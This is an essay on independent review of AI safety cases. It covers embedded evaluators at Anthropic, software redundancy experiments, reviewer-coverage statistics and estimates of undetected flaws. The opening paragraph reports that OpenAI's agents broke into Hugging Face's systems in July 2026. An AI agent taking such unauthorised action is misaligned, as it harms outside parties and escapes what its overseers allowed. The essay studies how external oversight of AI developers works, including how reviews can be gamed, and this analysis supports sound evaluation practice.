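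Even an unbiased outsider can't find flaws in something she never sees. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and later extended this to six. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. The investigators could therefore reconstruct what the agents did but could not study their training, one of the most likely places to find the cause.

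Time can be just as restrictive. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An OpenAI employee could have kept testing after the release and asked colleagues about odd results.

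A review's reliability also depends heavily on the developer's honesty. METR thought the practices it used in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report would not stand up to a developer that tried to game the review. METR had its own estimates of how long a task Claude models could complete, but it notes that it hadn't collected them for that purpose.

Outside reviewers can find different flaws from insiders, especially where staff are reluctant to question a convenient answer, if the reviewers can see the relevant evidence and have a reason to look hard. It doesn't follow that outsiders find more flaws, and insiders are probably better at finding those that require knowing how the company's systems fit together. Independence from the developer is also different from statistical independence between reviewers, since two organisations with no ties to the developer can still overlook the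 same hazard.

### An independent team that helped, and one that did not

There is a little experimental evidence that independent checking works. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Independent Verification and Validation* (Arthur, Gröner, Hayhurst and colleagues, 1999), from Virginia Tech and NASA's Langley Research Center, compared software development with and without an independent verification and validation team. With the independent team, the project detected faults earlier, spent less time removing them and ended with more robust software.

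This result is encouraging, but the study was small and looked at conventional software. It also compared having an independent team with having none, so some or all of the benefit may have come from having more people look for faults. A developer choosing between an outsider and one more insider would want an experiment that gave both the same hours and access, and measured how many of the outsider's findings the insider missed.

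The Nimrod disaster is the standard warning against relying on a developer's own safety case. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. The danger had been present in the design for decades. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and Haddon-Cave thought that a competent one would have exposed the danger in time.

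The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser on that safety case, the defence technology company QinetiQ. QinetiQ was separate from BAE Systems and advised the customer, not the manufacturer, so it would pass most formal tests of independence. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ nevertheless supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports, and he called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", so anyone who had gone through the reports and counted would have known that the work was unfinished.

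The Nimrod Review also described a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. A separate company can adopt this belief as easily as the manufacturer can. Similarly, months of public use of an AI system without a serious incident are evidence of safety, but they can also make a review feel like a formality.

Nimrod shows that formal independence is a poor substitute for checking the evidence, though a single case, studied because it went badly, can't show how often independent advisers fail. An employee who reads the test log is a better reviewer than an outsider who doesn't. Anyone relying on an outside review should therefore ask which documents the reviewer read and which results she recalculated, as well as who paid her.

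### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company. Six days later Anthropic named the first, the consulting firm Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its use and speak directly to employees. Similar access would give a reviewer at the invented company a fair chance of learning about its configuration files.

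Accenture also had a large commercial stake in Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which Anthropic (2025) described as a practice built around Claude, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on the model. A damaging safety report could therefore hurt a product that Accenture's consultants recommend to clients. When NPR asked about this conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to the companies' press releases, which don't mention the conflict.

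More than 100 people, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about embedded evaluators on the day of the announcement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* calls the signatories evaluators, while AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* calls them AI researchers. The signatories set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

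Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, although the letter's minimum conditions, as AFP quotes them, don't forbid a fixed fee. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture has about $70 billion in annual revenue, so it can survive without Anthropic's fee, and it would suffer badly if it hid a danger that later came to light. But Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to protect, and it still approved Enron's misleading accounts. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and it may well be one for testing safeguards. Relying on Accenture alone to say whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments seems much less wise, because an honest answer might embarrass a business partner.

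Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this as building capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it as investment in AI safety. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of the money will pay for people who examine Anthropic's models.

METR's arrangement is considerably stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms, and the contrast with Accenture is easiest to see side by side:

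| | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Comparable to an employee's", with details unsettled in September | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Control of reports | Probably needs approval, as Anthropic reserves this right for new evaluators | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
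| Money | Anthropic pays, and the firms have a joint business | METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses some of their products free |

METR can afford to refuse payment because it has other donors. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could make METR gentler with Anthropic, though it has still published criticisms of the company's evidence.

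The right to publish had to be negotiated. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods and conclusions. The terms announced on 15 October give METR most of what IEEE calls managerial independence. They are also better than the terms of METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, under which Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

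The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable, but some of the precautions under discussion would weaken the review. One is to have company staff observe the evaluators as they work, which could make employees less candid. Another is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to find a second reviewer because few people can do this work.

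METR has a team of six people at Anthropic, an arrangement Anthropic has compared to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. He told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

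A small team can find real problems. In March 2026 a single METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after three weeks of testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In Krell's experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems wherever they have time to look, but their findings reveal little about the rest of it. METR's successes likewise show that it is competent, but not how much it has covered.

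Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and its deal with Accenture is not exclusive. So far, the outside reviewers of its August 2026 Risk Report seem to have mostly covered different sections. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs permission to publish, and nobody has announced a second outside reviewer for that chapter. Accenture's alignment assessments may overlap with METR's work. It would be worth arranging that overlap deliberately, since the two organizations have such different incentives.

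### What laws and pledges require

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A single auditor would be enough to keep that promise, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

Illinois has gone further. From January 2028, its SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary, according to MINT Research. Illinois had already passed the law when NPR reported, after the White House meeting, that no law mandated outside evaluations. But the audit requirement had not taken effect, and a compliance audit is narrower than the evaluations under discussion. It is closer to verification than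 validation, so it may never test whether the company's rules are good enough.

In the European Union, the AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators in certain circumstances and give them adequate access, information and time. A company can do without them if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or if the company searches early and can't find anyone qualified.

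The accord and the Code set no minimum number of reviewers and don't require two reviewers to examine the same claim. MINT Research's account of the Illinois law mentions neither requirement. A developer could probably satisfy all three by hiring the same qualified firm every year.

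## Why separate reviewers miss the same flaws

Hiring a different firm each year would help less than it seems. Suppose Ana's firm reviews the developer's safety case one year and Ben's firm reviews it the next. Even if Ana and Ben never speak and neither depends on the developer, both could overlook the unread configuration files. That would be a shared miss, a flaw that every reviewer fails to find.

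Ana and Ben can miss the same flaws without copying each other. Some flaws are hard for almost anyone to notice, and the two reviewers may have learned from the same textbooks. Keeping them apart prevents copying but doesn't address these other causes.

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from people writing programs, not reviewing them.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The idea was in print by 1977, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest now that language models write programs cheaply. Like the case for overlapping reviewers, the case for N-version programming depends on multiplying failure probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

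Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

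The 27 versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. The difference is roughly 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

The program had to decide whether three radar points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. Knight and Leveson blamed these shared mistakes on gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification. Working at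 different universities or having more experience did little to prevent them. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that compilers and tests catch one-off slips, so the faults that survive are disproportionately the ones that many people make. If that is right, it is a problem for outside reviewers of safety cases, who usually see the document after the developer's staff have corrected the flaws they noticed. Several people have already missed the remaining flaws, which are probably harder than average for the next person to spot too.

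Redundancy still helped a great deal. The average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, whereas groups of three that decided by majority failed on about 4 in 100,000. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed on about one in a million. A developer who assumed independence would have been right to use three versions but would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of about 40.

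### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the programming process had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much variety. They also reported that their own experiment at UCLA had produced a different result, with very few identical faults among its six versions.

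Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which served only to screen out unsuitable programs. The average version had 554 lines, compared with 1,288 for UCLA's Pascal version, and both were tiny by industrial standards.

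Their most important point was that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, when what matters is whether versions fail on the same input. The four versions with the cosine mistake failed together because of it on only eight inputs, while other versions failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the program. So counting identical faults can't show that versions fail independently.

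A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities. The team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The programmers had followed a method close to UCLA's.

The critics still have one reasonable point, which is that a stricter process might reduce the number of shared failures. Knight and Leveson agreed that only a controlled experiment could settle this, and they limited their conclusion to the one problem their students had programmed. The finding that failures cluster is fairly secure, but it gives no reason to expect the same tenfold excess among reviewers of an AI safety case.

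### What uneven difficulty does to two reviewers

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs written in isolation can fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others. Knight and Leveson's programmers fit this explanation, since they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had troubled them most.

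The same mathematics applies to reviewers if we replace a failed input with a missed flaw. Let tᵢ be the probability that a reviewer using a given method misses flaw i. Ana and Ben both use this method and work separately, so their misses are independent for any particular flaw, and they both miss flaw i with probability tᵢ².

The developer doesn't know which flaws its safety case contains, so it needs the average over all of them. Write m for the mean of the tᵢ, and write each one as m + dᵢ, where dᵢ is how much harder than average flaw i is. Squaring gives m² + 2m·dᵢ + dᵢ². The dᵢ average to zero, so the middle term disappears, and the average of dᵢ² is by definition the variance. Therefore

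P(both miss) = mean(t²) = mean(t)² + variance(t)

The first term, mean(t)², is what you get by multiplying the two reviewers' average miss rates. The variance is never negative, so two reviewers who use the same method will both miss a flaw at least that often, and exactly that often only if every flaw is equally hard to find. If Ana misses a flaw, it is more likely to be a hard one, so Ben is more likely to miss it too.

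This applies even to good reviewers, because the extra term depends on how uneven the difficulty is, not on how high it is. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with an invented population of programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. About 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, and even the hardest inputs cause only one version in ten to fail. Under their model, getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

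They also found that adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of all versions fail on an input, a larger vote is more likely to get that input wrong. Similarly, if a developer dismissed any concern raised by only a minority of its reviewers, adding reviewers would make it more likely to dismiss the subtlest flaws, which most reviewers miss. If it investigated every credible concern, an extra reviewer could not cause it to dismiss a flaw that another had found.

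### Two different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by different methods. For reviewers, let aᵢ be the probability that one method misses flaw i, and bᵢ the probability that the other does. Then

P(both miss) = mean(a × b) = mean(a) × mean(b) + covariance(a, b)

The covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. It is negative when flaws that are hard for one method to find tend to be easy for the other, and the two reviewers together then miss fewer flaws than they would if their misses were independent.

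As an example with invented percentages, suppose half the flaws in a safety case are false statements and half are missing assumptions. A reviewer who checks each statement against its evidence misses 20% of the false statements and 80% of the missing assumptions. A reviewer who instead lists everything the model can affect and looks for gaps in the argument misses 80% of the false statements and 20% of the missing assumptions.

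| Reviewers | Type A missed | Type B missed | All flaws missed | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, using either method | 20% or 80% | 80% or 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Two, both using method 1 | 4% | 64% | 34% | 66% |
| Two, if misses were independent | | | 25% | 75% |
| Two, one using each method | 16% | 16% | 16% | 84% |

Method 1's miss rate for each type of flaw is 0.3 away from the mean of 0.5, so its variance is 0.3² = 0.09. If two reviewers both use method 1, the probability that both miss a flaw is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, where 0.25 is the probability if their misses were independent. If they use different methods, the covariance is −0.09, so the probability is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

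More reviewers are a poor substitute for the second method here. Five reviewers who all use method 1 find 83.6% of the flaws, slightly less than two reviewers who use different methods. The five find practically all the false statements, but each has an 80% chance of overlooking any given missing assumption, so together they still overlook about a third of the missing assumptions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Checkers and testers on a railway

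*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) works out this version of the theory for finding faults in a single program and applies it to an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. In that experiment, researchers trained half of a group of computer science students to check code by reading it and the other half to test what the program did. Each student then examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds that had occurred at real signalling contractors. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers.

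Some faults were much harder for one group than for the other. In the second program, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of checkers missed, while 81% of checkers missed another that only 28% of testers missed. From these rates Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults different pairs would miss:

| Who examines the program | Missed in program 1 | Missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
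| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair does best on both programs, even though testers are worse than checkers on their own. In program 2 the covariance is negative, so the mixed pair does better than it would if its two members missed flaws independently. In program 1 the covariance is slightly positive, so the pair does slightly worse than it would under independence. The gains over two checkers are modest, at about four and seven percentage points, compared with 18 in the invented example. Real methods probably overlap more than the invented ones.

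The researchers calculated the figures for pairs by multiplying individual miss rates for each fault, rather than by having pairs work on the programs. The figures therefore assume that two people miss any particular fault independently. The researchers also chose only faults that either method could in principle detect. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes flaws that neither method can detect and flaws that only one can, where a second method should matter most.

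Littlewood and colleagues also describe a case in which repetition does slightly better than mixing. They sorted the faults into two types and considered a hypothetical program with equal numbers of each. Two testers would miss 19.2% of its faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. But this calculation treats all faults of one type as equally hard to find, which, as they acknowledge, makes repetition look better than it is. Using the miss rates for individual faults instead gives about 23% for two testers and 19% for the mixed pair.

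Using one method twice can still catch more flaws than using two different methods once each, if one method is much better. Suppose method 1 misses 10% of type A flaws and 20% of type B flaws, while method 2 misses 60% and 40%. The covariance between their miss rates is negative, but using method 1 twice misses only 2.5% of flaws, while using each method once misses 7%.

A developer often won't know which method is better, and there is a useful result for that situation. The average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)² can't be negative, and multiplying it out shows that

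mean(a × b) ≤ ½ [mean(a²) + mean(b²)]

Using each method once therefore misses no more flaws, on average, than choosing one of the two methods at random and using it twice. If using either method twice would work equally well, using each once is at least as good. Littlewood and colleagues prove more generally that, under similar conditions, the best plan is to spread the effort as evenly as possible over all the available methods.

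### When the assumptions fail

The 84% in the invented example depends on the difficulty of the flaws staying fixed, the reviewers not communicating, and each review taking equal effort. None of these assumptions fully holds in real reviews.

How hard flaws are to find depends on the document. If the developer has already fixed most of the missing assumptions and 90% of the remaining flaws are false statements, using method 1 twice finds 90% of the flaws, while using each method once finds 84%. The two plans tie when 80% of the flaws are false statements. A developer who is confident about which kind of flaw remains can therefore do better by using the same method twice, although such confidence is often misplaced.

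How hard a flaw is to find also depends on the reviewer. A flaw's miss rate is an average over everyone the developer might have hired to use the method, and the formula assumes that the developer picks each reviewer separately. Suppose that half of all firms train their staff to ask about configuration files, and those staff miss the flaw 20% of the time, while staff at other firms miss it 80% of the time. Two reviewers picked separately both miss it 25% of the time, but two from the same randomly chosen firm both miss it 34% of the time. The variance calculation is the same as before, with firms in place of flaws, and it gives the developer a good reason to hire the two reviewers from different firms.

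Communication between reviewers can raise or lower the chance that they all miss the same flaw. Suppose Ana and Ben, working independently, would each miss a certain flaw half the time, so both would miss it 25% of the time. If Ben instead adopts Ana's view, both miss it 50% of the time. But if a question from Ana prompts the developer to correct a misleading diagram for both reviewers, each might then miss the flaw only 20% of the time. Even if Ben copies all of Ana's conclusions, both would then miss it 20% of the time, which is less than the 25% when they worked independently.

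Contact between software teams may make each less likely to fail, but it may also make the others more likely to fail when one does, so complete isolation isn't always best (Salako and Strigini, 2013, *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*). Aircraft makers have handled this trade-off differently. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. For safety cases, a sensible compromise is to send every reviewer the same factual corrections but not let reviewers share opinions until each has written down her findings.

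Equal effort matters because a second method may take longer than the first. In the invented example, if method 2 took four times as long as method 1, the mixture would still do slightly better than five uses of method 1, which find 83.6%. If it took five times as long, the developer would do better to use method 1 six times, which finds about 87%. A developer who gives the second reviewer a new method but only half the time she needs may lose most of the benefit.

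The formulas also describe averages over many possible reviewers. Salako and Strigini point out that a particular pair of programs may share no failures, or one may fail every time the other does. Pairs of reviewers can vary in the same way, so the 84% may not hold for Ana and Ben.

Putting real numbers into these models is hard, which is why *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the original one as essentially conceptual. The railway experiment shows that the task is easier for fault-finding, where researchers can plant flaws and see who misses them. For AI safety cases, researchers would need to give one case with planted flaws to several reviewers per method and record which reviewer missed which flaw. A total score for each reviewer would not be enough, because two reviewers who each find half the flaws might find the same half or opposite halves.

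## How many reviewers give useful coverage

Suppose each reviewer has the same chance p of finding any given flaw in a safety case, and one reviewer's success has no bearing on another's. All n reviewers miss a flaw with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 35% chance of finding each flaw, two reviewers together find 58% of the flaws on average, five find 88% and nine find 98%. If this held in practice, a developer could choose a level of coverage and look up how many reviewers to hire. But some flaws are harder to find than others, so real reviewers miss more of the same flaws than this calculation predicts. We can only learn how many more by measuring, and the most useful measurements come from software.

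### Nine teams and one document

In N-fold inspection, several small teams separately inspect the same document, and a moderator merges their lists of faults. Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold Inspection*, tried this on a 22-page user requirements document for a railway traffic control system, which contained 99 planted faults. A user requirements document describes what a planned system must do. Like a safety case, it is mostly prose and can go wrong by leaving something out. Each team of three final-year computer engineering students had six hours to find the faults.

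*An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) describes how the same researchers repeated the experiment with a standardised document and nine teams. On average, one team found 35.1% of the planted faults, and all nine together found 77.8%, according to a later paper by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*. If the formula were right, nine teams each finding 35.1% of the faults would together have missed only 2%. They missed 22%, about eleven times as many.

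Kantorowitz and colleagues ran six more experiments at the Technion in Israel, using two much shorter documents. One was a two-page description of a computer system for a costume shop, with 18 planted faults, and the other was a three-page description of a missile launcher, with 17. Final-year students again worked in teams of three. Coverage rose from 38.9% with one team to 83.3% with seven for the costume shop, and from 36% with one team to 76.4% with eight for the missile launcher. These results are close to the railway ones, even though the documents were very different.

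Teams given 20 minutes for the costume shop document did about as well as teams given 40. Expertise mattered much more than time. When first-year students inspected the missile document, one team found 20.1% of the faults and seven teams found 58.8%, well below the final-year students' results.

Reviewers' instructions can also affect what they find. In one run, the instructor forgot to tell the students to look for missing information and missing functions, and the students found so few faults of those kinds that the researchers discarded the run. A developer who gives every reviewer the same incomplete brief could get a similar result without noticing, because a real safety case has no planted faults to check the reviews against.

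In the first costume shop experiment, none of the 18 planted faults was found by all seven teams, and three were found by no team. If the paper numbers its faults consistently, those three were the lack of online help, the lack of a definition of an invoice, and the failure to separate seasonal stock from other stock. All three are omissions, but so were 11 of the 18 planted faults, so three faults picked at random would all be omissions about one time in five.

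### Between one team and nine

A developer deciding whether to hire a third reviewer needs to know how much coverage that reviewer would add. The curves below give a rough idea. They pass through the railway results for one team and nine, but the values in between are illustrative, not measured.

The simplest curve is based on the assumption that 22% of the faults are invisible to every team and that each team has a 55.1% chance of missing any other fault. Coverage from n teams is then 0.78 × (1 − 0.551ⁿ).

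The other curve follows a pattern that Kantorowitz and colleagues saw in their results. When they ranked the faults by how many teams found each, the numbers fell roughly in a straight line to zero, and no team found the last few faults. The curve fits the railway results if a team has a 79% chance of finding the easiest fault and that chance falls steadily for harder faults, reaching zero for the hardest 11%.

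| Teams | Formula with equally hard faults | 22% of faults invisible | Difficulty rises gradually | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35.1% |
| 2 | 58% | 54% | 52% | |
| 3 | 73% | 65% | 61% | |
| 4 | 82% | 71% | 66% | |
| 5 | 88% | 74% | 70% | |
| 9 | 98% | 78% | 78% | 77.8% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 78% | 84% | |

On both fitted curves, most of the benefit comes from the first few teams. The second and third together add 26 to 30 percentage points, while the sixth through ninth together add only 4 to 8.

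On one curve, teams beyond the ninth find no new faults, while on the other they keep finding a few more. The two curves are hard to tell apart in a small experiment. If each team has a 5% chance of finding a particular fault, seven teams will all miss it 70% of the time, and it will then look just like a fault that nobody could find.

These figures are for teams of three students, who were looking for planted faults and knew what types to expect. Reviewers of an AI safety case have no such list of fault types, so a cautious developer should expect lower coverage from the same number of reviewers.

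### Four reviewers who did no better than two

A study of professional programmers inspecting real code had a less encouraging result. For *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues spent 18 months with a Lucent Technologies team writing a compiler for telephone-switching software. Across 88 inspections, they randomly set the size of each inspection team at one, two or four reviewers, and sometimes had two teams inspect the same code. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

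Single reviewers found fewer defects than pairs and were so ineffective that the researchers stopped using them early. Teams of four found no more defects than pairs, as far as the researchers could tell, and two separate pairs did no better than one.

This is puzzling because the reviewers hardly ever found the same defects. The median overlap between their lists was zero, both in pairs and in teams of four. Members of teams of four each found about as many defects as members of pairs, so four lists with almost nothing in common should contain about twice as many defects as two.

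The meetings where reviewers agreed on a final list may be part of the answer. Teams of four threw out a larger share of the problems their members brought, and Porter and colleagues suspected that some of those problems were real. The meetings also helped, since 30% of the defects first came up there. But a real problem can go unfixed if a reviewer's colleagues talk her out of reporting it. A developer can avoid this by keeping each reviewer's original list and responding to every item on it.

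Chance may explain some of the rest. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines, and inspections found about 12 defects per thousand lines, so a typical inspection found three or four. Two reviewers can easily find no defects in common when there are so few. Only 13 of the inspections used a team of four. Porter and colleagues had calculated beforehand that even five inspections of each kind could reveal a fairly small difference, but this depended heavily on how much the number of defects varied between pieces of code.

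The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a bigger committee finds more flaws. It is weaker evidence that a third or fourth person reading a long safety case separately would find nothing new, because a long document has more flaws to find.

In Les Hatton's 2008 study of checklists in code inspection, individuals found 53% of the faults and pairs found 76%. The independent formula was nearly right, predicting 78% for a pair. But a study of pairs can't show whether the formula works for larger groups, because the three curves in the table above are only a few points apart at two teams and as much as 20 points apart at nine.

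Finding security flaws seems to take more reviewers. In a 2013 study of security code review, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so hiring only reviewers who raise few false alarms may mean hiring those who find the fewest real vulnerabilities.

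### Where the number five comes from

Usability testers often say that five evaluators are enough. The usual source is *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993). They analysed 11 studies in which test users tried an interface or specialists inspected it, and fitted the independent formula to each. One person found 31% of the problems on average, and at that rate five people would find 84%.

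The fitted rate varied widely around the average, from 12% for a suite of office programs to 58% for the most expert evaluators of a telephone banking system. Five people would find 47% of the problems at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one.

The number of problems each evaluator found in the banking system also depended on their expertise. Three groups examined it separately. On average, an evaluator with no usability training found 22% of the problems, a usability specialist found 41%, and a specialist who also knew about telephone interfaces found 60%. At these rates, it takes about four untrained evaluators to match one person with both kinds of expertise. Similarly, one safety case reviewer who understands both the model and how the company uses it might find as many problems as several who understand neither.

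These percentages probably overstate coverage. Schneider and colleagues knew how many faults they had planted, but Nielsen and Landauer had to estimate the total number of problems from the ones people had found, so their total could easily leave out problems that everyone missed.

Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a usability problem. Even when they look at the same interface or watch the same test session, they often report different problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. Rolf Molich compared professional usability teams between 1998 and 2011 and repeatedly found large differences between any two teams' reports. Some differences arise because one team missed a real problem, and others are differences of opinion. Counting every reported problem as real makes each team's coverage look low. Excluding problems that only one team reported would raise measured coverage,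 but it might remove the most valuable findings.

The figures of two, five and nine come from studies that measured different things. The nine were teams of students looking for planted faults, the five were individuals whose coverage depended on an estimated total, and the two comes from pairs at Lucent that had only a few defects to find. None of these numbers carries over directly to AI safety cases, for which nobody has published a comparable value of p.

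### Estimating how many flaws remain

A developer with two separate reviews can use the overlap between their findings to roughly estimate how many problems both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose Ana finds 12 real flaws in a safety case and Ben finds 10, with six on both lists. Ben found six of Ana's 12, or half. If he also found half of all the flaws, then his 10 are half of the total, which must be 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so four remain. In general,

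estimated total = (Ana's flaws × Ben's flaws) / flaws on both lists

The estimate is weak because it assumes that Ben finds flaws in general as often as he finds those on Ana's list. The flaws on her list are probably easier to find than average, since one reviewer has already found them. Ben's success with them makes him look better at finding flaws than he is, so the estimated total is too low.

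The curve with invisible faults shows how large the error can be. Suppose a document has 100 faults, 22 of them invisible. Two teams find about 35 each and share about 15.7, so the estimated total is 35 × 35 / 15.7, or 78, which leaves out the 22 invisible faults. The developer would think the teams had found 70% of the faults when they had found 54%.

In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) tested such estimates on real requirements documents for satellite ground software. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents, and later development had revealed the defects they missed. The researchers compared the estimate from every possible group of two to six inspectors with the true number of defects.

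For pairs of inspectors, the formula above gave no estimate 29% of the time, which happens when the two lists have nothing in common. Its other estimates were never too high and were typically about a third too low. With six inspectors, the typical error was about 7%, but a developer with six separate reviews needs the estimate less than a developer with two.

Other methods allow for flaws of unequal difficulty. The jackknife, which Briand and colleagues generally preferred, relies on the flaws that only one reviewer found. If there are many of those, there are probably many that nobody found. In its simplest form, with n reviewers,

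estimated total = flaws found + (flaws found by only one reviewer) × (n − 1)/n

The estimated share of problems found can depend a good deal on the method used to estimate the total. In the office programs that Nielsen and Landauer analysed, 15 test users ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user each. Their fitted formula put the total at 166, so the test would have found 87% of the problems. The simple jackknife puts the total at about 216, which would lower the share found to 67%.

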